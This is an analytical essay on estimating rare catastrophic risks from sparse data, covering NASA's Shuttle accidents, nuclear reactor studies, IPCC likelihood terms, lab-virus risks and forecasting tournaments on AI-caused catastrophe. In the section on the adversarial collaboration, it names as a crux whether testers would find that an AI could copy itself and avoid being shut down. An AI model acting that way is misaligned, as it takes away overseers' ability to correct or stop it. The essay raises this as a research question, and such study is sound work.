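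The details are poorly documented. Jones, an engineer at NASA, takes them from a book from 2000 and a magazine article from 1989. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002) introduces the story with "Legend has it". But other accounts agree on the main point. Boyer (2018) also states that NASA abandoned the method because it believed the estimated risk was too high, and did not use it again until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

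NASA had good reason to distrust the Apollo figures. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) explains that the analysts had used deliberately cautious failure rates for each subsystem, and that the effect compounded when the rates were combined. If a mission needs 100 subsystems to work and each fails once in 1,000 flights, the mission succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If the analyst cautiously enters a failure rate of 3 per cent for each subsystem, the calculated chance of success drops to 4.8 per cent. The flight record is also evidence against the low figure. Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and if each attempt had really had a 5 per cent chance, the probability of a record that good would have been one in ten million.

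Jones thinks the frightening estimates helped produce that record, because they made everyone at NASA obsessive about safety, especially after a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in 1967. This is compatible with Paté-Cornell and Dillon's explanation, since a number can be far too pessimistic and still lead people to fix things. NASA dropped the method, though it could have kept it and corrected the analysts' inputs.

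Instead, engineers listed each component, how it could fail and what would happen next, and put those that could destroy the vehicle on a critical items list. This is the lowest of Paté-Cornell's six levels of detail, at which analysts identify a hazard without estimating its likelihood. This method works badly when the list is long. A review after Challenger expanded the Shuttle's list from 2,369 items to 4,686, and managers could not tell from it which to fix first. A part that almost never fails may matter less than several backup parts that tend to fail together. When NASA later commissioned probabilistic studies of two Shuttle systems, the analysts found that a few items on the list accounted for most of the risk, and that parts with a lower criticality rating could contribute up to 30 per cent of it.

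Within a few years of NASA abandoning the analysis, Paté-Cornell and Dillon write, people there were casually quoting failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million per flight. NASA also needed a proper risk study before it could launch the Galileo probe on the Shuttle, because the probe carried plutonium. The study's contractor found that solid-fuel rocket boosters had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA "decided to assume" one in 1,000 instead, or even one in 10,000. Jones quotes an Air Force review that found "no quantitative justification at all" for the change. NASA's Johnson Space Center put the risk of a booster failure at one in 100,000.

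A booster failure destroyed Challenger in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman allowed for improvements since the early models and thought special care might bring the failure rate slightly below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000.

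NASA officials had objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. Jones adds in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (2019) that after the accident, NASA's chief engineer still put the risk at about one in 100,000, based on "engineering judgment".

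Challenger was on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to about 12 per cent, so the record did not support the managers' figure. There had also been warnings on earlier flights, when hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On one of these flights the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and managers called this a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through under its normal load, the crack would not show that the bridge was three times as strong as it needed to be.

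A later Bayesian analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger indicated a failure probability much higher than NASA's estimate. NASA therefore had more data than its managers used. They had no Shuttle losses to count and no accepted way of converting O-ring damage into a probability, and it was easier to treat each safe return as proof that the damage did not matter.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss per 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the risk per flight had been one in 100,000, and 39 per cent if it had been one in 100.

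### Would a number have saved the Shuttle?

Jones concludes that the Administrator's decision during Apollo was the fundamental cause of both accidents. Because nobody was calculating the risk, designers gave up the launch-abort and crew-escape systems of earlier spacecraft, placed the crew beside the rockets instead of above them, and covered the vehicle in fragile tiles. They saved weight and money without seeing how much each choice reduced safety.

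Jones is probably right that the design was the deeper problem, but his own evidence makes it doubtful that a risk analysis would have changed it. The Shuttle was politically unpopular, and NASA had promised cheap and frequent flights to save the program. When NASA had to produce a risk figure for Galileo, it replaced the contractor's rate with a lower one. It might also have lowered the risk estimate in an analysis of the Shuttle's design in the early 1970s.

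A missing number doesn't easily explain the Columbia accident either. By then NASA had been doing probabilistic analyses for years. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* gives the agency's estimate at the time as one in 145 per mission, which implies a 55 per cent chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 113 missions. An analysis of the heat shield in the early 1990s had found that insulation breaking off the fuel tank was part of the danger to the tiles. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of the tank's insulation had punctured the edge of its wing. NASA had a reasonable estimate and a description of the hazard, but it kept flying without fixing the insulation.

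The evidence supports a weaker claim than Jones's: without numbers, NASA could not check its own confidence. The National Academies' post-Challenger review, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, contrasted "psychological" confidence, which is a good feeling, with "engineering" confidence, which comes from knowing how big the risk is. It accepted that nobody could know the Shuttle's true loss rate, and proposed that NASA publish a curve showing how probable each possible rate was given all the evidence. A wide curve would show how little anyone knew. Managers who believed the rate was one in 100,000 would have had to draw a narrow curve around that figure and list their evidence.

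### A margin for causes nobody has thought of

Even a careful analysis before the Challenger accident would have underestimated the risk. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analysts used what they had learned in 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of earlier missions, and put the first flight's at about one in 12. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, then removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to see what a good analysis would have concluded at the time. Just before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what such an analysis would have estimated.

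Benjamin and colleagues recommend leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable one. If NASA will accept one loss in 150 flights and expects unknown causes to multiply the risk by five, the calculated risk must be no higher than one in 750. This resembles the model-error formula, but the allowance is based on past accidents instead of a guess about how often arguments are flawed. A NASA handbook calls for such a margin, and the agency's safety advisory panel asked for a "healthy" one in 2014. Benjamin and colleagues note, though, that traditional safety policy did not require one, while engineers routinely had to keep reserves for cost and weight.

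The multiplier is hard to choose. By the same kind of comparison, it was about ten for the early Soviet Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and three for the American Atlas. It was roughly one for the Delta, because its designers had replaced the parts that kept failing on its predecessor. Anyone setting a margin for a new rocket therefore has to decide which old rocket it resembles, which is the reference-class problem again. But even a rough multiplier between one and ten is better than leaving out unknown causes, which amounts to assuming there are none.

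### The Reactor Safety Study

America's nuclear regulator at first made the opposite mistake and published an estimate despite the missing data. In the early 1970s the country was building dozens of large reactors and none had suffered a meltdown, so there was no record from which to calculate an accident rate. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead built an estimate from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. Their Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its executive summary, the Reactor Safety Study compared the danger from 100 reactors with more familiar dangers, and found that a reactor accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many.

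The comparison was quotable but hard to justify. The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their 1978 report, the reviewers said they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. They found gaps in the data, faulty statistics, and poor treatment of human error and of events, such as fires and earthquakes, that can disable several systems at once. They thought the executive summary misrepresented the study and had encouraged people to misuse it. But they praised the method of tracing accidents step by step and urged the Commission to use it more widely.

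In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and announced that it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk reliable. It offered no replacement, but told its staff to keep using the method where the data were good enough. NASA, by contrast, had given up this kind of analysis and ended up with a total that nobody could support.

Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most, and the Lewis group had complained that the Commission was not acting on this finding. The ranking of hazards was more useful than the estimate of total risk, and it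 did not depend on that estimate being right.

The total also turned out better than its critics might have expected. By 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues calculate a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's figure. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the study's. Three accidents are few enough for luck to matter, but if the study's figure had been right for all these reactors, the chance of three or more would have been only 4 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. It still fits the view of Lewis and his colleagues that the estimate was in a plausible region but the stated uncertainty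 was too small.

### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, is unusual in having written rules for withholding a probability. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separate two things that authors can state about a finding. *Confidence* runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. It is not a probability. *Likelihood* is one, and each term stands for a range:

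| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

What authors may state depends on what they know about the quantity in question, such as rainfall in some region.

| What the authors know | What they state |
|---|---|
| The processes behind it are poorly understood, or nobody can measure them | Only how much evidence there is and how far experts agree |
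| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | A confidence level, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible |
| A range for it | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise a confidence level |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, normally with at least high confidence |
| A full spread of probabilities | The spread itself, including the extremes |

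The guidance also requires authors to give a "traceable account" of the evidence behind each judgement, which is close to the weak form of the principle. They may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know, because readers will assume that somebody worked out the 33 to 66 per cent range the phrase stands for. IPCC authors therefore cannot follow Alexander's rule that a wholly ignorant person should answer 50 per cent.

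IPCC authors do not follow the panel's guidance on confidence levels very closely. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts who were working on the panel's reports in 2018. The guidance recommends giving no confidence level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12 per cent of the experts declined to give one in that case.

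The experts' interpretations of the scale's terms also often differed from the official definitions. Kause and colleagues asked them for the range of probabilities that best fitted each phrase. For "likely" with high confidence, half of the ranges fell within the official 66 to 100 per cent, but with medium confidence only 18 per cent did. For "very unlikely", the shares were 42 and 20 per cent. With medium confidence, the experts' ranges shifted towards 50 per cent, as if the confidence level described the probability. The test was strict, because an answer of 60 to 90 per cent for "likely" counted as wrong even though the guidance describes the boundaries as fuzzy. The result is still discouraging, because the people who write the reports had so much trouble keeping confidence and likelihood apart, and politicians and journalists have less practice.

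### Sea level and climate sensitivity

The panel's best-known refusal came before this guidance, in its 2007 report. The panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, depending on emissions. The range left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, which the models could not reproduce. The panel wrote that it understood these effects too poorly to assess their likelihood, or to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea-level rise.

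Readers still saw a range that ended at 59 centimetres, down from 88 in the 2001 report, and some newspapers announced that the panel had cut its forecast. The range had narrowed partly because the panel treated the uncertainties differently, and the same passage warned that larger values were possible. This explanation was honest and easy to find, but people repeated the number because it was easier to repeat than a sentence.

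Later reports filled much of the gap. In 2013 the panel gave a likely range that reached 98 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high. In 2021 it gave 63 to 101 centimetres for a similar case, but could not rule out a rise approaching two metres because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. It had low confidence in that higher figure and gave it no probability. With this information, a harbour authority can build a wall for a one-metre rise and leave room to raise it later.

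The panel withheld much less about climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In 2007 it gave a best estimate of about 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C. In 2013 it widened the range to 1.5 to 4.5°C and gave no best estimate, explaining in a footnote that different lines of evidence did not agree. Studies based on the warming since the 19th century had produced lower estimates than climate models had.

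In 2021 the panel restored its best estimate of 3°C, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. By then researchers had found a reason for the low values. The pattern in which the oceans had warmed so far had held back some of the warming, so the historical record made the climate look less sensitive than it is. Researchers had also learned more about clouds and about climates in the distant past. In 2013 nobody knew which line of evidence was misleading, so keeping 3°C then would have hidden a disagreement that researchers later resolved, even though the figure ended up the same. The public lost little in the meantime because the panel still published a range.

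### Laboratory accidents with dangerous viruses

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and ordered an assessment of the risks and benefits.

Two published estimates showed how much depended on missing data. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health researcher Thomas Inglesby used federal records of four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at American high-containment laboratories, or 0.2 per cent a year. They assumed that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading widely, and so put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that a laboratory did this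 work. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own laboratory had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, answered that general records did not apply to a laboratory with its extra safeguards. He estimated fewer than one such escape in 33 billion years. The estimates differed by a factor of more than three million, mostly because the two sides disagreed about which laboratories and precautions to count.

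Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed the risks for the government, delivered its report in 2016. It found too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes or infect themselves to estimate absolute probabilities reliably, so it mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. Such a comparison can work without those data because the unknown quantity may cancel out. If a is the yearly chance that a worker becomes infected, and s is the chance that one infection starts an epidemic, the yearly risk of an epidemic is a × s. When a modified virus has five times the s of the natural strain, work on it is five times as risky whatever a is, provided that accidents are equally common with both.

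The comparison can show which experiments deserve the most scrutiny, but not whether any of them is acceptable. If s is 10 per cent for the modified virus, the yearly risk is one in 5,000 when a is 0.2 per cent and one in ten million when a is one in a million. Many people would accept the second risk but not the first.

The government resumed funding in December 2017 and required a special review of proposals for the most dangerous experiments. It still had no single system for recording accidents across all American laboratories, so the reviewers had to judge each proposal without the figure Gryphon could not find.

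### What followed from each decision

The cases differ in whether the institution explained its decision, whether anyone then collected the missing data, and whether people took the lack of a number as a sign of safety.

| Decision | Explained at the time? | Better data afterwards? | Taken for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA ends risk analysis during Apollo | No | Not until after Challenger | Yes, by NASA's own managers |
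| Nuclear regulator disowns its total, 1979 | Yes, after an outside review | Yes, though Three Mile Island gave the main push | Little sign of it |
| IPCC gives no upper bound for sea level, 2007 | Yes, beside the range | Yes | By some readers, who took 59 cm as the limit |
| IPCC gives no best estimate of sensitivity, 2013 | Yes, in a footnote | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Gryphon gives mostly relative risks, 2016 | Yes | Hardly | No, since funding had stopped |

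Refusing to give an estimate seems to do more good when the institution says what is missing. The IPCC pointed to the flow of ice in 2007 and to conflicting evidence in 2013, and other scientists could work on both. NASA gave no public reason, so outsiders could not say what evidence should bring the numbers back. The IPCC does not deserve all the credit for the research on ice sheets, because the satellite pictures would have drawn researchers to them anyway.

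Gryphon's assessors were just as specific about the data they needed but got much less of it. Glaciologists with funding can measure glaciers themselves, but laboratories hold their own accident records and have little to gain from publishing them. The laboratories also faced no penalty for the missing data, whereas the Basel Committee makes banks hold more capital when they cannot find enough prices.

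Whether people mistake a missing number for safety seems to depend on whether the activity continues in the meantime. NASA kept flying, and its managers came to treat each safe return as evidence. While the American government was withholding money for virus research, nobody could treat the lack of an estimate as permission. The problem with the sea-level estimate was that it was partial. An engineer designing a sea wall in 2007 had to choose some height, and 59 centimetres was the largest figure in the table. The panel could have made the omission harder to miss by printing the range as "18 to 59 centimetres, plus an unknown amount from faster-flowing ice".

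## How accurate numbers based on little data have been

The IPCC uses seven terms for likelihood, and the US intelligence agencies use a similar scale, from "remote" to "almost certain". Such scales are based on the assumption that people who judge events without good statistics cannot make finer distinctions. If so, an analyst who writes "17 per cent" instead of "unlikely" gives the reader no more information. Researchers can test this on events that happen soon, and they have recently begun to check forecasts about AI too.

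### What rounding costs

In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were good, and approved the disastrous landing at the Bay of Pigs. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) begins with this story, but tests whether words lose information even when the reader knows exactly what they mean.

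Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Its 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues calculated each forecast's Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the middle of a category and measured how much worse the scores became.

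| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, on the official intelligence scale | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| Two, like "we judge that" it will or won't happen | 31% worse | 562% worse |

*Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, here the top 2 per cent each year. Their losses look enormous partly because their errors were so small to begin with that a slight increase was large in proportion. A typical superforecaster could still distinguish about 11 levels of probability. Training for an hour and working in a team both helped people make finer distinctions, but education and skill with numbers made no clear difference.

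Across the whole group, replacing percentages with the official scale's seven well-defined words reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. But this calculation assumes that readers convert each word back into the right number, which Kennedy did not do.

These results support giving numbers for only some of the events that have no statistics behind them. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. The benefit of precision was also doubtful for small probabilities. Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises forecasts that are nearly certain and wrong. For forecasts below 14 per cent, rounding to the middle of the category, about 7 per cent, improved the typical result by 7.5 per cent, though superforecasters still lost accuracy. This matters for catastrophic risks because nearly all estimates of them are small.

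### A tournament about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate how likely various disasters were by 2100. The participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded people for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

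According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, despite months of argument and a financial reward for persuading others.

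Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. These dangers have little in common technically, so the estimates probably reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of each subject. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction. Roughly half the experts dropped out before the end. The figure of 3 per cent therefore comes from those who joined and stayed, and could differ a good deal from the view of AI researchers in general.

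### What has happened since

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

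| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same advance in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

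Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, so they were less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

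Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend formula. This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on the same people's estimates of extinction risk, because there is no trend to extend.

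The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but the most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. That could change in 2030, when the next large group of questions closes. So far, the data do not support rejecting the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent on the grounds that they misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad.

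### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters went on underestimating AI after the tournament. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares many such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

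Todd also scores his own forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent by September. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test as a small step, although the same pace of progress could later take the score from 10 to 20.

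Forecasters had time to correct such mistakes but didn't fully do so. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. An event with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, so this one miss proves little. But nearly all the mistakes have been in the same direction, which bad luck would not explain.

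Longer deadlines make the forecasts look better. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The solution that came less than a year later is consistent with that forecast, but the forecast gave little sign that it would come so soon.

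Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They have been less accurate about what AI can do. Forecasting a catastrophe requires both kinds of judgement, because the risk depends on how capable AI becomes, what people do with it and how well they control it.

### Why the two sides still disagree

In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The groups spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many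 participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussion, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. The participants then looked for a *crux*, a question whose answer would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

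A larger effect was hardly possible. If a sceptic thought it likely that a test result by 2030 would raise their estimate to 20 per cent, their estimate would already be much higher than 0.12 per cent. Only a result they considered improbable could raise it that much.

Progress in AI's abilities was mostly not a strong crux either. Both groups already thought AI was about 90 per cent likely to exceed humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, so recent successes in mathematics need not change the sceptics' views much. The sceptics were more doubtful that AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction, or that it could easily kill everyone.

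When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes, the groups almost agreed, with a median of 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. The typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the typical sceptic expected it in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Neither group can look up how often each kind of comparison has been a good guide, so this is the reference-class problem again.

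The disagreement may not matter for some decisions. One sceptic thought that governments should respond in the same way whether the chance that 60 per cent of humanity dies is 1 per cent or 25 per cent. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That makes sense if the peers would have good reasons, but it also means that the estimates of 11 people in a group are not independent.

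### How the question changes the answer

Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk hundreds of thousands of times lower when the institute asked for odds and listed some rare events first. The test changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which one lowered the answers. In a discussion of the tournament, one reader proposed a test that pairs percentages with mostly very rare examples and odds with common ones. Low answers in percentages would then suggest that the examples were the cause.

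An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on them could be a thousand times weaker than on the public and still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. The tournament's reading list on AI also included seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 per cent, and participants may have been reluctant to give very different numbers.

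Researchers are also subject to such effects. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to disastrous results from losing control of AI than to any disastrous results from AI, although the second outcome includes the first. Organisers can also make mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report, described in *Introducing LEAP*, after critics found that it had misinterpreted one question. The question asked panellists to predict the panel's later verdict on AI progress, not to estimate how probable each kind of progress was.

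### The current estimates

In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed LEAP's experts on the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In September, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which produces an estimate for a similar question.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| By 2050 | 2% | 6% |
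| By 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes the median of weekly forecasts by four AI models, each of which searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The median was 6 per cent, so the other two models must both have answered at least 4.5 per cent, well above Opus 5. Agreement among the three higher forecasts is weak evidence, because AI models learn from much of the same text and can find the same published forecasts online.

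LEAP's estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1 per cent if progress is slow until 2030, and at 5 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the experts' overall figure of 2 per cent may be too low by their own reasoning. Correcting for this alone would raise it to about 5 per cent at most.

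In the same survey, experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. They gave a one in four chance that such a disaster, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Together these estimates imply a chance of roughly 15 per cent by 2031, which can be checked against events fairly soon.

### What parity with superforecasters means

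The Forecasting Research Institute consults AI models because they have become good at forecasting. It compares them with people on a test called ForecastBench. Superforecasters were still ahead in autumn 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported results in *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. "Parity" here means that the difference in scores is too small to distinguish from chance (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

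Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable. Another objection is that ForecastBench supplies the current prediction-market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, so someone who copied it would have done very well.

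A separate contest supports the same conclusion as ForecastBench. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the spring of 2025, but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026. On ordinary questions, AI is now about as good as very good human forecasters.

Catastrophes differ from those questions in several ways. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* think AI does best where data are plentiful and worse where data are sparse. AI models have also been weaker at conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that the institute found a marked drop in accuracy on such questions about a year ago. A government that wants to know whether a law would reduce the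 risk needs a conditional forecast. The institute is now testing AI models on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can replay a saved game with one change and see what difference it makes.

Mistakes about rare events also have little effect on ordinary forecasting scores. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to something with a true chance of one in a million, the estimate is 10,000 times too high but adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score for the question. For comparison, the best AI model in the autumn of 2025 had an average score of 0.101.

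### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below a floor, set here at 1 per cent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95 per cent chance of the better score.

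The two differ only on events with a true probability below ε. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is about

ε²/4 with the logarithmic score, and ε³/3 with the Brier score

For ε = 0.01, F's average advantage is 0.000025 with the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 with the Brier score. Luck moves the score on a single question by far more, typically about 0.5 with the logarithmic score and 0.2 with the Brier score. Averaging over n questions reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of √n, so the number of forecasts needed to detect F's advantage grows with the inverse square of that advantage. This number is proportional to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹² forecasts when ε = 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the constants, and including them raises the numbers to about two billion and two trillion.

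These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and one of them may simply get luckier ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 questions out of 100 and the luck on those cancels. The number needed falls to about

10.8/ε² with the logarithmic score, and 8.1/ε² with the Brier score

or 108,000 and 81,000 questions for ε = 0.01. Only about 1,080 of the 108,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Around 5 of those events would happen, while G's forecasts would imply 11. An organiser who asked only about such rare events could therefore manage with roughly 1,100 questions.

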